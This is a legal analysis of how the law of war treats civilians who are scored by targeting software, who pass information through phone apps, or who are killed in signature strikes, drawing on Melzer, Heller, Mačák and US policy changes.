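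Whether the presumption binds states outside the Protocol is disputed. Vestner (2024), in *The Law of Targeting's Mechanisation and Objectivisation*, finds no clearly established customary rule and notes that the Protocol gives no clear guidance on how certain an attacker must be. For years the United States flatly denied that customary law contained the presumption. For wars within a state, Melzer relies on the ICRC's 1987 commentary, which applies the presumption there too but is not binding.

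### The American reversal

According to *2023 DoD Manual Revision* (2023), a post in the Lieber Institute's Articles of War series, the 2015 US manual quoted both of the Protocol's rules on doubt but asserted that customary law contained no presumption of civilian status for persons or objects. The concern was that a presumption would increase the risk to civilians and undermine respect for the law, since fighters who can count on the benefit of the doubt would have more reason to hide among civilians. Articles of War also discusses a related objection from Hays Parks, a US military lawyer, that the presumption shifts the burden to the attacker. That seems unfair when the defender is the one who knows how a building is being used.

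On 31 July 2023 the department changed its position. Its announcement, *Defense Department Updates Its Law of War Manual*, describes a "legal duty" to presume that persons and objects are protected unless the available information indicates that they are military objectives. As written, this goes further than Article 52(3) because it covers every kind of object. Although one government's change of position does not create a customary rule, it weakens the argument that custom contains no presumption, because a leading opponent of the presumption now derives one from the principle of distinction, which binds every state.

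Many military lawyers disliked the change. *DoD's law of war about-face is problematic for both civilians and warfighters* (2023) argues that it could endanger civilians and warfighters alike. A lawyer writing in Articles of War reported that every military practitioner he had spoken to reacted unfavourably. He complained that doubt almost always exists in targeting, and that the department's lawyers may now have to advise commanders to apply the presumption without being able to say how much certainty would overcome it. Michael Meier, a senior Army adviser on the law of war, had argued in the same series of posts that the presumption already reflected US practice, so on his account little had changed. Voss (2023), in *The Limited Impact of Changes to the Defense Department's Law of War Manual*, also expected a limited effect, and some confusion about how to apply the new text.

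The word "indicates" supports those who expected little to change. According to Articles of War, the manual describes the presumption as the "starting point" for a commander's good-faith judgment, and it does not specify how strong contrary information must be. A score of 0.83 is information, and someone could say it indicates Yusuf is a fighter, which would end the presumption as soon as the program produced the score.

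The 2023 text apparently still stands. Nobody has reported its repeal as of early December 2026, and Just Security's lawyers cite the manual throughout their answers on the Iran war as the US position. But the institutions around it have changed. According to Human Rights Watch's *US Defense Secretary's Media Remarks on Rules of Engagement* (2026), Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth replaced the top lawyers of the Army, Navy and Air Force and abolished the "civilian environment teams" meant to limit harm to civilians. A presumption of civilian status in case of doubt is of little use unless someone has the job of raising doubts, and fewer people now have that job. In June, Breaking Defense's *In memo to CENTCOM commanders, Cooper warns of duty to protect civilians* (2026) described a reminder from the head of US Central Command to his commanders. In August, Rose and Allam's *Senior officers advised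 Hegseth to keep civilian-protection program. He axed it anyway* (2026) reported that the department might partly restore the wider programme.

### How sure is sure enough?

Lawyers and governments have used several standards of certainty. To compare them, suppose that 0.83 were an accurate probability that Yusuf is a fighter, which is a very generous assumption.

Under a standard of reasonable belief, the officer asks what a reasonable commander would conclude in good faith from the information available. He can consider facts that no program takes into account, such as an informant's grudge against Yusuf. But two reasonable officers may disagree about the same file, and an officer whose only information is the score may find it reasonable to believe it.

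A balance of probabilities would require only that Yusuf is more likely than not to be a fighter, so it would not protect him. Vestner treats 50% as the lowest possible threshold, because below it the army is more uncertain than certain. Treating 50% as sufficient is hard to reconcile with Article 50(1), because an army that sees a 49% chance that a man is a civilian is plainly in doubt about him.

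An attacker required to be nearly certain of its target would not strike Yusuf. The Obama administration adopted a near-certainty standard in 2013 for strikes outside areas of active hostilities, requiring near certainty that the target was present and that no civilians would be hurt. It adopted the standard as policy and did not concede that the law required it. The standard suits a small number of planned strikes, but infantry under fire could hardly ever meet it.

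Melzer prefers a standard that varies. He says the certainty required cannot be as high as in a criminal trial and must reflect what an attacker can reasonably achieve in the circumstances. The relevant facts include the available intelligence, the urgency, and the harm that a wrong decision would do to the attacker's forces or to civilians. Simple algebra, which is not Melzer's, can illustrate such a standard. Let *p* be the probability that a person is a fighter, *B* the harm that would result from sparing him if he is one, and *C* the harm of killing him if he isn't. Attacking is then expected to do more good than harm only if *pB* is greater than (1 − *p*)*C*, which means *p* must exceed *C*/(*B* + *C*).

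If killing a civilian (*C*) is nine times as bad as sparing a fighter (*B*), the threshold is 90%. If the man may be about to shoot a soldier, *B* rises, and when it equals *C* the threshold falls to 50%. Yusuf is asleep and the army can watch him for another week, so *B* is small. If it is a nineteenth of *C*, the threshold is 95%, and the army should leave him alone.

This varying standard seems closer to how careful soldiers behave than any fixed one, but it has two weaknesses. First, the commander estimates *B*, and one who wants to attack can describe every target as urgent. Second, the law forbids attacks on civilians however much an army would gain from them, and it weighs harm against advantage only under the separate rule of proportionality. A defender can reply to the second point that the formula never permits an attack on a known civilian and only sets how sure the attacker must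 be, which has to be settled somehow. The first weakness is harder to dismiss. An army that gives an officer twenty seconds for each file could claim that he could not have been more certain in that time. Melzer's standard makes sense only if it requires as much certainty as the army could have reached in the time it actually had.

### Writing down a percentage

Vestner argues that armies using AI will have to define the level of certainty at which doubt ends. He gives 80% as an example and allows the figure to vary by target and situation. The best reason for writing the figure down is that one already exists, because somebody typed 0.8 or 0.9 into the program that scored Yusuf. While it stays in a settings menu, a commander can lower it without anyone outside the unit knowing. Publishing it as a legal minimum would let lawyers review it and allies compare it with their own. Vestner thinks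 that shared figures could eventually make the law itself more definite, though he recognises that states may prefer vague law that leaves their options open.

The best argument against a percentage is that the score doesn't measure what an attacker must legally determine. The score from the hurried analyst's program shows how closely Yusuf resembles people on a payroll, including teachers. If the legal minimum were 80%, his 0.83 would count as permission to attack, and an officer who might have asked what Yusuf actually does would have a reason not to ask.

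Another common objection is that a percentage threshold makes the killing of civilians official policy. If the probabilities were accurate, an army that attacked people at exactly 80% would expect one in five of them to be civilians. Publishing that figure would be ugly, but the reasonable belief standard also tolerates mistakes, and nobody has to count them. The objection about what the score measures is more serious. It is a reason not to treat a percentage as sufficient grounds for an attack, but an army could still use one as a minimum. It could rule out every attack below 90% and, above that level, still require the officer to find evidence of the person's role. The army should also say whether 90% is the probability that the person fights, that he belongs to the armed wing, or merely that the group pays him.

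## When passing on information makes a civilian a lawful target

Suppose the army can't show that Yusuf belongs to the armed group, but it finds a message he sent to the neighbourhood chat on Tuesday afternoon, saying that soldiers had parked two armoured vehicles behind the bakery. If he was taking a direct part in hostilities when he sent it, the army could lawfully have attacked him at that moment, even though he has never touched a weapon and has no role in the group. His score can't establish whether he was, and the only other evidence in the file is the text of the message.

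The treaties use the phrase "direct part in hostilities" without defining it, and most lawyers start from the definition that Melzer wrote for the ICRC. It covers specific acts, so a person's job, relatives and opinions do not count, and an act must pass three tests to qualify. Mačák (2023), in *Will the centre hold?*, lists France, Germany, Denmark and Colombia among the states that have endorsed the tests, though other states word theirs differently. (Kubo Mačák is himself a legal adviser at the ICRC.)

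### Harm, causation and purpose

The act must be likely to do enough harm, a requirement Melzer calls the threshold of harm. Even slight harm to the enemy's military operations or capacity usually meets it, as does killing or injuring civilians or destroying their property. Melzer's examples of military harm include clearing the enemy's mines, tapping its high command's telephones and sending targeting information for an attack. The harm need not happen, as long as it was likely. But failing to help an army does not count as harming it, so a villager who refuses to act as a lookout keeps his protection whatever his reasons.

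The act must also cause the harm directly, which for Melzer means in "one causal step". Planting a roadside bomb meets this test, but assembling it in a workshop does not, even though an unbroken chain of events links the assembly to the explosion. The test does not depend on whether the act was indispensable. Civilians who supply an army with food are not taking a direct part in hostilities, even though the army could not fight without food. One of several lookouts at an ambush is taking a direct part, even if the ambush would have worked without him.

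Taken alone, the one-step rule would exclude most of the people involved in a drone strike, since one person flies the aircraft, another illuminates the target, others collect data and a commander gives the order. Melzer therefore also counts an act that is an integral part of a concrete, coordinated tactical operation that directly causes the harm. Passing on information can qualify in this way. The experts whom the ICRC consulted discussed a woman who repeatedly looked into a building where troops had taken cover, to show the attackers where they were. Her status depended on how important her information was to carrying out the attack, and the experts compared her to a fire control system, the equipment that aims a gun.

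Finally, the act must be specifically designed to cause the harm in support of one side and to the detriment of the other, a requirement Melzer calls belligerent nexus. Civilians who block a road so that rebels can escape are taking a direct part in hostilities, but refugees who fill the same road while fleeing are not, even if they delay an army just as much. The test depends on the objective purpose of the act, not the person's private motives, which soldiers can't assess in a split second. One harsh result is that a child, or someone forced to fight, can lose protection.

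Melzer makes an exception for civilians who are "totally unaware of the role they are playing", such as a driver who does not know that his vehicle contains a remote-controlled bomb. The driver remains protected, and an attacker must count his expected death as civilian harm. This exception is important here because most people whose data ends up in a targeting pipeline do not know it is there.

Yusuf's message probably fails the test of purpose if he wrote it to keep his neighbours away from the bakery. Greipl, D'Cunha and colleagues (2025) write in *International Humanitarian Law and the Growing Involvement of Civilians in Cyber Operations*, a joint report of the ICRC and the Geneva Academy, that people film and report soldiers for many reasons, including to warn their families or to collect evidence of crimes. Schmitt reaches a similar conclusion about Sentry, a Syrian air-raid warning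 app, in the Lieber Institute's *Using Cellphones to Gather and Transmit Military Information, A Postscript* (2022). Sentry's users report aircraft, and the app estimates their course and sends out warnings. Schmitt finds that these reports pass the tests of harm and causation, because opposition fighters could also use the warnings, but fail the test of purpose, because the app exists to get civilians into shelters. He would decide differently if someone used it to alert a military unit. On this reasoning, Yusuf keeps his protection from attack if fighters merely happen to read the neighbourhood chat, but loses it if he sent the same words to their mortar crew.

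### "For such time"

Both 1977 Protocols contain this limit. Melzer counts preparation and travel as part of the act. Loading bombs onto an aircraft for tomorrow's raid counts, as does gathering intelligence for a specific attack, but moving bombs to a depot for unspecified future use does not.

A civilian regains protection when the hostile act ends and loses it again if he starts another. Lawyers call this the revolving door, and many soldiers resent it. Melzer defends it as an integral part of the law because a civilian who is doing nothing hostile poses no military threat at the time. He also doubts that anyone can reliably tell which civilians have fought repeatedly and mean to do so again. An army that scores civilians on how likely they are to join a future attack is making a prediction that Melzer thinks is too unreliable to justify killing them.

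Israel's pursuit of the people who carried out the attack of 7 October 2023 has made this limit publicly disputed. Just Security's *"Hunting" the October 7 Attackers* examines a *Wall Street Journal* report of May 2026 that an Israeli task force had identified and killed hundreds of people involved in the massacre, in which about 1,200 Israelis died. The task force apparently uses captured videos, facial recognition, intercepted communications and location data. Its targets range from senior Hamas commanders to a person who drove a tractor through the border fence. According to Israeli media, the military's own international lawyers advised that lethal force must be preventive, not punitive, and the military rejected some strikes for that reason. A military spokesperson appeared to reject those reports, saying the policy was to act against all participants "regardless of their membership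 in a terrorist organization" and in accordance with international law.

Everyone agrees that the tractor driver was a lawful target while breaking the fence. In the ICRC's view, a driver who belonged to no armed group stopped being one on returning to Gaza. The Israeli scholar Yoram Dinstein would have extended the period as far "upstream" and "downstream" of the fighting as is reasonably required. The United States takes a position between the two. It holds that civilians who repeatedly take part may be lawful targets for the duration of their participation, and it looks for an unbroken chain linking preparation, attack and return. Israel's High Court ruled in 2006 that civilians who take part in a chain of attacks are not protected between those attacks, but that someone who took part once or sporadically and then broke off contact is protected.

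Just Security concludes that even on Dinstein's view, the vast majority of the attackers would no longer be lawful targets for what they did that day. To be a lawful target now, the driver would have to be a current member of a fighting group or be taking part in new hostilities. Having taken part on 7 October can be evidence of either, but it is not enough by itself. Israel may still arrest and try the driver, and hundreds of people from Gaza are awaiting trial. A face match from a 2023 video may prove beyond question who was driving the tractor, but however accurate the match is, it can't show what that person was doing in 2026.

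When the hostile act is sending a message, the civilian is a lawful target for only a very short time. Mačák argues that participation ends once the civilian has provided the information, even if the photograph they sent stays on their phone. *Smart Tactics or Risky Behaviour?* (Winther and Nilsson, 2023) explains that Schmitt and Major Casey Biggerstaff favour a longer period, which starts when the civilian begins actively looking for enemy forces and lasts until the civilian has finished reporting and stopped looking.

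If a man sends ten reports a year, all of them qualify, and each takes five minutes, he is a lawful target for 50 minutes a year, or about 0.01% of the time. If he also spends an hour looking before each report, and that hour counts, he is a lawful target for a little over 0.1% of the time. An army that has his name on a list of informants and strikes when it happens to find him at home will almost certainly be attacking a protected civilian in either case.

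### Six civilians and their data

A civilian may supply an army with information deliberately, for pay or without knowing it. The table applies Melzer's tests to six cases.

| Person | Likely harm | Direct causation | Belligerent nexus | Lawful target? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot user who reports a tank | Yes, if the report is precise | Only as part of a specific attack | Usually | Sometimes, and briefly |
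| Person whose holiday photo an army scrapes | Possibly | Hardly ever | No | No |
| Person whose phone location an army harvests | Possibly | Possibly | Unaware, so the exception applies | No |
| Owner of a hacked street camera | Possibly, but the hacker causes it | Not by the owner | No | No, though the camera may be |
| Distant worker who labels targeting data | Possibly | Only for a specific attack | Usually, if the worker knows the purpose | Rarely |
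| Informer who gives general background | Rarely enough | No | Usually | No, on Mačák's reading |

Ukraine's e-Enemy (*eVorog*) is a Telegram chatbot that people use to send photos, videos and locations of Russian forces to the Ukrainian army. About 400,000 Ukrainians had used it by May 2023, according to Winther and Nilsson. The defence ministry told users to delete their exchanges with the chatbot afterwards, adding that this "can save your life". Winther and Nilsson think using the chatbot as intended may well amount to direct participation in hostilities, because the chatbot appears to pass information straight to the armed forces for targeting.

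Mačák is more cautious and thinks most reports sent through such apps are too general or too insignificant to qualify. He gives the example of a report that would qualify because it provides the exact coordinates of a particular military objective as part of a concrete operation to attack it. Greipl and colleagues add that a civilian's report would also qualify if an attack relied mainly on it and the two were clearly linked in time.

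Suppose a tank stops under some trees at two o'clock, a woman sends its picture and position, and Ukrainian artillery fires at that spot at ten past two. Her case closely resembles that of the woman who looked into the building. If an analyst instead adds her picture to a map of the brigade's movements over the past month, she has contributed only to general intelligence. She does the same thing in both cases and may never find out how her picture was used. A tank crew that sees her holding a phone can't know either.

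Mačák accepts that the answer depends on what the receiving army does with the report. It seems odd for a person's protection to depend on something that neither she nor the people who might shoot her can see. Melzer's focus on likely harm partly solves this, because we can then ask what could reasonably be expected when she sent the report. Near the front, where guns may be ready to fire, a report of a stationary tank is likely to lead to a quick strike, while a description of yesterday's convoy is not. If the people who might shoot her still can't tell whether she is a lawful target, they must presume that she is protected.

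A mistake about who is a lawful target affects more than one person. Another Ukrainian app, ePPO, lets civilians report incoming drones and missiles by pointing a phone at them and pressing a button. Schmitt finds that its users sometimes take a direct part in hostilities. While they do, Russia may lawfully attack them, and it need not count them among the expected civilian deaths when it attacks something else nearby.

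The holiday photo is a much easier case. A tourist posts a picture of her children on a beach, with a radar station on the hill behind them, and years later an army's software copies it from her page. The picture may be very useful to the army, but she did nothing designed to harm anyone, and someone else had to find the image, work out where it was taken and decide to attack. A more difficult case is the stranger who locates the radar from her picture and publishes the coordinates. McDonald (2025), in *Digital Connectivity and Digital Informants in War*, observes that this stranger has done the same work as someone who sends the coordinates privately to an army. Melzer's tests distinguish the two by whether the work forms part of a specific attack, and posting coordinates publicly usually does not.

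People whose phones give away their location are in much the same position as the driver with the hidden bomb. Schmitt tests this point on contributors to the American company Premise, who do more than carry a phone. As of 2019, Premise had about 600,000 contributors in 43 countries, whom it paid for small tasks such as photographing places or reporting food prices. The *Wall Street Journal* reported that Premise also worked for the US government, and that in 2019 it proposed to a special operations task force in Afghanistan that its contributors could covertly monitor mobile masts and Wi-Fi signals. The company designed such tasks so that contributors would not necessarily know whom they were working for.

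In his Lieber Institute post, Schmitt would withdraw protection only from contributors who know, or reasonably should know, that their act has a military purpose. He rejects the argument that the purpose is military whatever they believe, and compares them to civilians whom an army tricks into evacuating a city so that they block the enemy's advance. The "should know" test has a weakness, because an attacker might claim that every contributor ought to have known once the *Journal* had published its story. A shopkeeper in Kabul who was paid to report the price of flour had little reason to read it. Someone whose phone only passes its position to a weather app has performed no task. Greipl and colleagues go further and hold that installing an app never removes protection by itself, even if people can use the app to report troops, and whatever it does in the background.

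The owner of a hacked street camera has done nothing to lose his protection either. The camera itself may still become a military objective if its pictures contribute effectively to an attack. Melzer gives the example of a truck that carries ammunition from a factory to a port. The enemy may attack the truck, but it must count harm to the civilian driver when it judges whether the attack is proportionate. The same would apply to a shopkeeper standing under his hacked camera.

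A camera owner who learns of the hack and leaves the camera running probably keeps his protection from attack, since he has only failed to prevent harm, like a villager who refuses to be a lookout. He would lose that protection if he turned the camera to follow a convoy so that the hackers could attack it. In Tehran, Iran's own forces would have had the motive to attack such an owner, because Iran was the side being watched, though Iran could also have switched the camera off.

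A worker in another country draws boxes around vehicles in drone footage for a few cents each. Melzer's closest comparisons are weapons researchers and munitions factory staff, who build up an army's capacity to fight but keep their protection from attack. Labelling old footage to train a program falls in the same category. If the worker instead checks live footage and confirms that an aircraft is about to hit the right vehicle, he is analysing tactical intelligence for an attacking force, and living 5,000 kilometres away does not protect him. The case is less clear when labels drawn at noon improve a program that the army uses the same evening. They probably still count as building capacity, because they improve every later detection and are not tied to a particular attack.

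The ICRC's experts did not fully agree even about older occupations. Some doubted whether protection could extend to a scientist of decisive importance, such as a nuclear weapons expert in the Second World War, and the experts were divided over people who make improvised bombs for armed groups. A labeller has two further defences. He may be unaware of his role because nobody told him what the footage was for. And if his country is not at war, human rights law and the limits on using force in another state's territory will usually rule out a lethal attack on him there.

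The informer tells an intelligence officer who leads the local militia, which families resent it and where it used to keep its weapons. Mačák regards gathering and sharing general information as indirect participation at most. Otherwise, he points out, people fleeing to a camp would become targets by telling officials where they had seen soldiers, as would a civilian air traffic controller who reported approaching enemy aircraft. The second edition of the *Tallinn Manual* takes a wider view, calling it an "unambiguous example" of direct participation to gather information on enemy operations by cyber means and pass it to one's own armed forces. Mačák considers that too broad, and his examples are convincing. It would be strange for an informer to lose his protection by emailing information that he could have given in person without losing it.

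The answer changes if the officer's troops are going in tonight and he asks which window the militia's leader sleeps behind. It may also change for a person who supplies an armed group with tactical intelligence all year, since he could have a continuous combat function. An informer who remains a civilian can still face arrest and trial under domestic law. The law of war does not prohibit adult civilians from taking a direct part in hostilities, but it does not shield them from prosecution for doing so.

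### Too narrow, or too wide?

Critics who find the Guidance too narrow mostly object to its rule on causation. Schmitt, who broadly accepts the three tests, has called the reference to "one causal step" unfortunate. Wallace, Reeves and Powell, whom Mačák quotes, think the United States' case-by-case approach may suit military operations better because it is more flexible.

McDonald makes a more practical objection. At its extreme, he says, the restrictive reading makes a digital informant a lawful target only if an army uses his information directly for an attack, and only for the second or so it takes him to send it. Soldiers cannot know how the enemy will process a report, or time a shot to the moment the informant sends it, so in practice people could directly help to kill soldiers without any risk of lawful attack.

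Other critics worry that the Guidance lets armies kill too many people. At the ICRC's meetings, some experts thought the phrase "adversely affecting" military operations was so vague that armies might take it as permission to kill civilians without military necessity. Some also feared that allowing attacks on people returning from a hostile act would invite needless killing. Greipl and colleagues report that the phrase is a greater problem online, where a very wide range of activities could be said to hamper an army. However, Melzer's text excludes cutting off electricity or manipulating computer networks unless this has military effects or is likely to cause death, injury or destruction.

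McDonald finds a wider reading as troubling as the narrow one. It could cover amateurs who locate military bases on satellite images. He thinks it is hard to state a principle that covers digital informants but not huge numbers of ordinary internet users.

But his version of the narrow reading is stricter than Melzer's. Melzer counts intelligence gathering for a specific attack as preparation, so a spotter who climbs onto a roof to find a tank for a waiting gun crew is already taking part in hostilities as he climbs. The narrow reading mainly benefits the passer-by who happens to see a tank, sends a picture and goes home. Under it, soldiers may not treat him as a target, but they can still move the tank, jam the network, confiscate his phone or arrest him. They may also use force under the rules on policing and self-defence if he poses a grave threat. In battle, those alternatives may be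 slow or dangerous, and soldiers may die as a result. The wide reading still seems worse, because soldiers would have to guess which of the many people holding phones were the enemy.

Governments that ask civilians to report enemy troops can reduce the danger to them. Greipl and colleagues want such apps to state the risks during installation and use, and to tell people how to protect themselves. States must also take all feasible measures to keep children under fifteen out of hostilities, and Winther and Nilsson suggest an age limit. The design of the app also matters. McDonald notes that Ukraine has built tools for reporting Russian forces into its general platform for government services. If people can't use the other services without having the reporting tool, its presence on someone's phone isn't evidence of what they have done with it.

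### When a phone is enough

In December 2022 Nikita Chibrin, a Russian deserter, described what can happen when soldiers ignore that point. He had served in the 64th Separate Guards Motor Rifle Brigade, which Ukraine accuses of war crimes in Bucha and other towns near Kyiv. *'There are maniacs who enjoy killing,' Russian defector says*, by Pleitgen, Otto and Kottasová, quotes him as saying that the unit had a "direct command to murder" anyone who shared information about its positions. If people merely had a phone, he said, "we were allowed to shoot them".

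Chibrin did not claim to have witnessed any murders. According to The Moscow Times' *Russian Deserter Says Ready to Testify on War Crimes in Ukraine* (2023), nobody could independently verify his account, though documents and photographs he gave to the *Guardian* showed him stationed with the brigade. The Kremlin denied any part in the mass killings. Winther and Nilsson mention the cynical possibility that the Russian authorities planted the story about phones to make the killings look like a response to spying.

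Spotting can't explain the killings in Bucha. Novaya Gazeta Europe's *NYT reveals names of 22 Russian servicemen who used phones of murdered* (2022) summarises a *New York Times* investigation that identified 36 victims, almost all civilians and some prisoners of war. Russian soldiers interrogated and executed unarmed men of fighting age. They also killed people who crossed their path by chance, including children fleeing with their families and people cycling home. The investigation concluded that the killings were part of a deliberate effort to secure a route to Kyiv.

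An order like the one Chibrin described fails all three of Melzer's tests, because owning a phone isn't an act. Winther and Nilsson consider it a breach of the law, and possibly a war crime, to attack people on a general presumption that anyone with a mobile phone is taking part in hostilities. Greipl and colleagues add that soldiers who see a civilian filming them must not simply assume that the pictures will go to the enemy. Soldiers may not execute even a genuine spotter once they have captured him, because he can no longer harm them and the loss of protection is not a punishment.

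Software could have a similar effect without anyone giving such an order. Suppose analysts list the phones that were near twenty ambushes and train a program to find others like them. If many of those phones have a reporting app installed, the program may treat the app as a sign of hostility and give a higher score to everyone who has installed it, including people who have never sent a report. A feature based on timing has much the same fault, though it looks more careful. "Sent data from within 500 metres of the vehicle in the ten minutes before the attack" would pick out both the spotter and a neighbour who rang her mother when she saw soldiers in the street.

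McDonald expects the difficulty to become more pressing as armies code such distinctions into their targeting systems. Greipl and colleagues want rules of engagement that tell soldiers what they may do when they can't establish why a civilian is using a phone. A soldier at a checkpoint can at least ask to see the last picture someone took, but an analyst who knows only that an app is on a phone has no evidence of any act, let alone one happening now.

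## Signature strikes on people whose names are unknown

Since at least 2008, the United States has killed people in what officials call signature strikes. These are attacks on people whose identities are unknown but whom analysts judge to be fighters because their behaviour matches a pattern, or "signature", linked to fighters. A personality strike, by contrast, targets a particular person whom officials have already named. Byrne (2018), in *A Dangerous Custom*, considers signature strikes more prone to error because they rest on circumstances and observed behaviour instead of intelligence about one individual.

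An objection to signature strikes needs more than the missing name, because the law of war doesn't require attackers to know who their targets are. A soldier who shoots back at a man in a window rarely knows who he is, but has seen the act that makes him a target. In a signature strike, the attacker has often seen only behaviour that is innocent in itself, and has to infer from a great distance that the person is a lawful target.

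Strikes on named people can also kill the wrong person. On 2 September 2010 the NATO-led force in Afghanistan announced that it had killed Muhammad Amin, a Taliban deputy governor, and nine other militants in a convoy. According to Geographical Imaginations (2012), the geographer Derek Gregory's blog, the researcher Kate Clark found that the dead man was Zabet Amanullah, a parliamentary candidate's election agent, and that the other nine were campaign workers. Special forces had followed phones and mapped who called whom. "We were not tracking the names," someone told Clark, "we were targeting the telephones." This was officially a personality strike, but it relied on the same kind of inference as a signature strike.

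### Pakistan and Yemen

In early 2008 President George W. Bush relaxed the rules for Pakistan's tribal areas. Operators no longer had to confirm that a suspected leader was present. They could attack a convoy that looked like one carrying fleeing al-Qaeda or Taliban leaders if they judged the risk to civilians low. Barack Obama was uneasy when he learned of the practice. A CIA official reportedly told him that the agency could see many men linked to terrorist activity without necessarily knowing who they were, and he answered, "That's not good enough for me." He still let the strikes continue in Pakistan, and in April 2012 he authorised them in Yemen.

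By then signature strikes made up the vast majority of American drone attacks, according to an abstract by the legal scholar Kevin Jon Heller in Opinio Juris' *New Article on the Legality of Signature Strikes*. He cites a Reuters report that of 500 "militants" killed between 2008 and 2010, only 8% were the kind of leaders or organisers whose identities the CIA could have known beforehand.

The U.S. government never published its signatures. ProPublica's *How Does the U.S. Mark Unidentified Men in Pakistan and Yemen* collected the descriptions that officials, mostly anonymous, gave reporters. In Pakistan they ranged from a compound where people were assembling a car bomb to "large groups of armed men". Cameron Munter, a former ambassador to Pakistan, gave the definition as "a male between the ages of 20 and 40". For Yemen, officials described stricter rules that required evidence of a plot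 against Americans, but experts told ProPublica that some strikes there seemed to target local militants.

### Heller's two questions

Officials defended the strikes largely as self-defence. Heller, then at Melbourne Law School, thought this answered only part of the problem. According to the UCLA International Institute's (2013) report on his lecture, a strike abroad can violate both the sovereignty of the state where it lands and the right to life of the person it kills. A good claim of self-defence may resolve the sovereignty issue, but the attacker must still justify the killing, under the law of war if there is an armed conflict and under human rights law if there isn't.

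For strikes that the law of war governs, Heller asks two questions. The first is whether a person who fits the signature would be a lawful target. The second is whether the evidence shows that the person fits it. The strike is lawful only if both answers are yes. Better surveillance helps to answer only the second question. A sharper camera may show that a man is carrying a rifle, but if carrying a rifle does not make him a lawful target, the sharper picture does not make the strike lawful.

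The verdicts in this table are Heller's, and the examples are invented.

| Signature | If true, is the person a lawful target? | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Transporting weapons | Yes | A man driving a load of rockets to fighters |
| Being in a known al-Qaeda compound | Yes, but if the compound is mainly civilian, only during military use | A fighter at a base that stores explosives |
| Being a man of military age in an area of known terrorist activity | No | A 25-year-old buying bread |
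| Consorting with known militants | No | Yusuf mending the group's generator |
| Travelling by truck with other armed men in an area al-Qaeda controls | No | Villagers taking their rifles to a wedding |
| Facilitating terrorist activity | Depends on the help given | A guide for a fighting unit, but not a man who lends it a room |

Heller approves of strikes on people transporting weapons, but not on people who are merely armed, since nearly all men in Yemen are. Melzer would be stricter, because he argues that a civilian driving ammunition to a port may not be targeted. An attacker would also need to know where the weapons were going and whether the driver belonged to the armed group.

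The signatures that Heller rejects would not justify an attack even with perfect evidence, though the UCLA report describes them as failures of evidence. Even if the army had a birth certificate for the man buying bread and a recording of everything Yusuf said to the fighters, neither man would have done anything that removes his protection. Two of the three features behind Yusuf's score, his calls to members and his night visits to a watched building, are just forms of consorting.

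The disputed signature, "facilitating", covers several different activities. Heller counts guiding an armed group, supplying ammunition during hostilities and gathering military intelligence in enemy territory as adequate grounds for a strike, but not recruitment, propaganda, financing or providing food and lodging. An officer who reads only "facilitator" in a file can't tell which of these the person did.

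Heller's method also works on signatures that officials described loosely. Dennis Blair, a former Director of National Intelligence, spoke of armed men who get into pickup trucks and head towards the Afghan border. If they are fighters on their way to an attack, they are already lawful targets. But Blair's description would also fit smugglers, or tribesmen going home. To pass the first question, the signature would have to include the requirement that the men are going to fight. The evidence would then have to show this, in addition to the rifles and the direction of travel.

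Heller points out that confirming membership of an armed group requires tracking someone over a long period, with intercepted communications and informants. Armed forces are unlikely to devote that much effort to low-ranking men, who were the usual victims, and the United States had few sources in the tribal areas of Pakistan and parts of Yemen. He adds that the government kept both its signatures and its evidence secret.

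A strike in Yemen on 17 December 2009 shows that even when a signature is adequate, the evidence that a target matches it can be faulty. The target was an alleged training camp for an al-Qaeda affiliate. According to the lawyer Pardiss Kebriaei, a cruise missile killed 41 members of two families in a village, about half of them children, and a Yemeni parliamentary committee found errors in the coordinates.

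Even two correct answers don't settle whether a strike is lawful, because other people may be present. *What's Wrong with "Signature Strikes"?* discusses a January 2015 strike on an al-Qaeda compound near the Afghan border that killed two hostages, the American Warren Weinstein and the Italian Giovanni Lo Porto. The CIA was apparently right about the compound, but it didn't know that al-Qaeda was holding anyone there.

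### The defence, that fighters are known by what they do

Fighters who wear no uniform and appear on no public register can be recognised only by what they do. An official told the *Los Angeles Times* in 2010 that the CIA made sure its targets were people "whose actions over time have made it obvious that they are a threat". Melzer also relies on conduct, counting repeated participation in hostilities among the signs of a combat function. If only named people could be attacked, groups would benefit from hiding their members' names.

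Signature strikes also killed people whom the United States badly wanted to kill. A US official said in 2011 that they had killed twice as many "wanted terrorists" as personality strikes. In June 2015 a signature strike killed Nasir al-Wuhayshi, the leader of al-Qaeda in Yemen, although the CIA did not know in advance that he was there, according to Roll Call's *Al-Qaeda Leader Killed in Signature-Based Drone Strike* (2015), which cites the *Washington Post*.

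A defender of signature strikes could also raise this argument against Heller. The defender might say that consorting with a group's members is evidence that a man belongs to the group, not a crime for which he is being punished, and that his membership makes him a target.

That reply depends on how strong the evidence is. Anyone who lives near a fighter, sells him bread, treats his wounds or tries to talk him out of fighting also meets him. If consorting counts only as evidence, the attacker still needs some way to distinguish the fighter from his neighbours, and Heller's second question becomes harder to answer.

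So the defence works for conduct that is itself hostile. People assembling a car bomb are lawful targets whatever their names are. The defence works much less well for conduct that is merely common among fighters. Watching for longer doesn't necessarily help, because observers who expect a threat tend to find one. In Uruzgan, Afghanistan, in 2010, a drone crew followed three vehicles for about three hours. Gregory describes how the crew took cylindrical objects for rifles, saw adolescents as "military-aged males" and treated prayer as a sign that the people were Taliban. Helicopters then killed at least 23 people, and the crew recognised the victims as civilians only afterwards.

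The successes are weaker evidence than they appear, because a count of dead leaders doesn't show how many other people died or who they were. The Council on Foreign Relations quotes a *New York Times* report that the Obama administration in effect counted all military-age males in a strike zone as combatants unless intelligence proved them innocent after their deaths. An army that keeps records this way will rarely find out that a signature was wrong.

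### Kabul, 29 August 2021

On 26 August 2021, as American forces were leaving Afghanistan, an Islamic State suicide bomber killed 13 US service members and about 170 Afghans at Kabul airport. The US had intelligence about another planned attack, possibly involving a white Toyota Corolla. Three days later analysts picked out such a car and followed it with drones for about eight hours without knowing who was driving.

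The driver was Zemari Ahmadi, who worked for Nutrition and Education International, an American aid organisation. He picked up a laptop, gave colleagues lifts and filled plastic containers with water to take home, because deliveries to his neighbourhood had stopped. The analysts believed he had visited an Islamic State safe house and was loading explosives. When he pulled into his courtyard, a missile killed him and nine members of his family, seven of them children.

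The Pentagon called this self-defence against an imminent attack, not a signature strike, but Heller's questions apply to it too. A man driving a car bomb towards soldiers is plainly a lawful target. The evidence that Ahmadi was doing this consisted of the common type of car he drove and the series of errands he ran.

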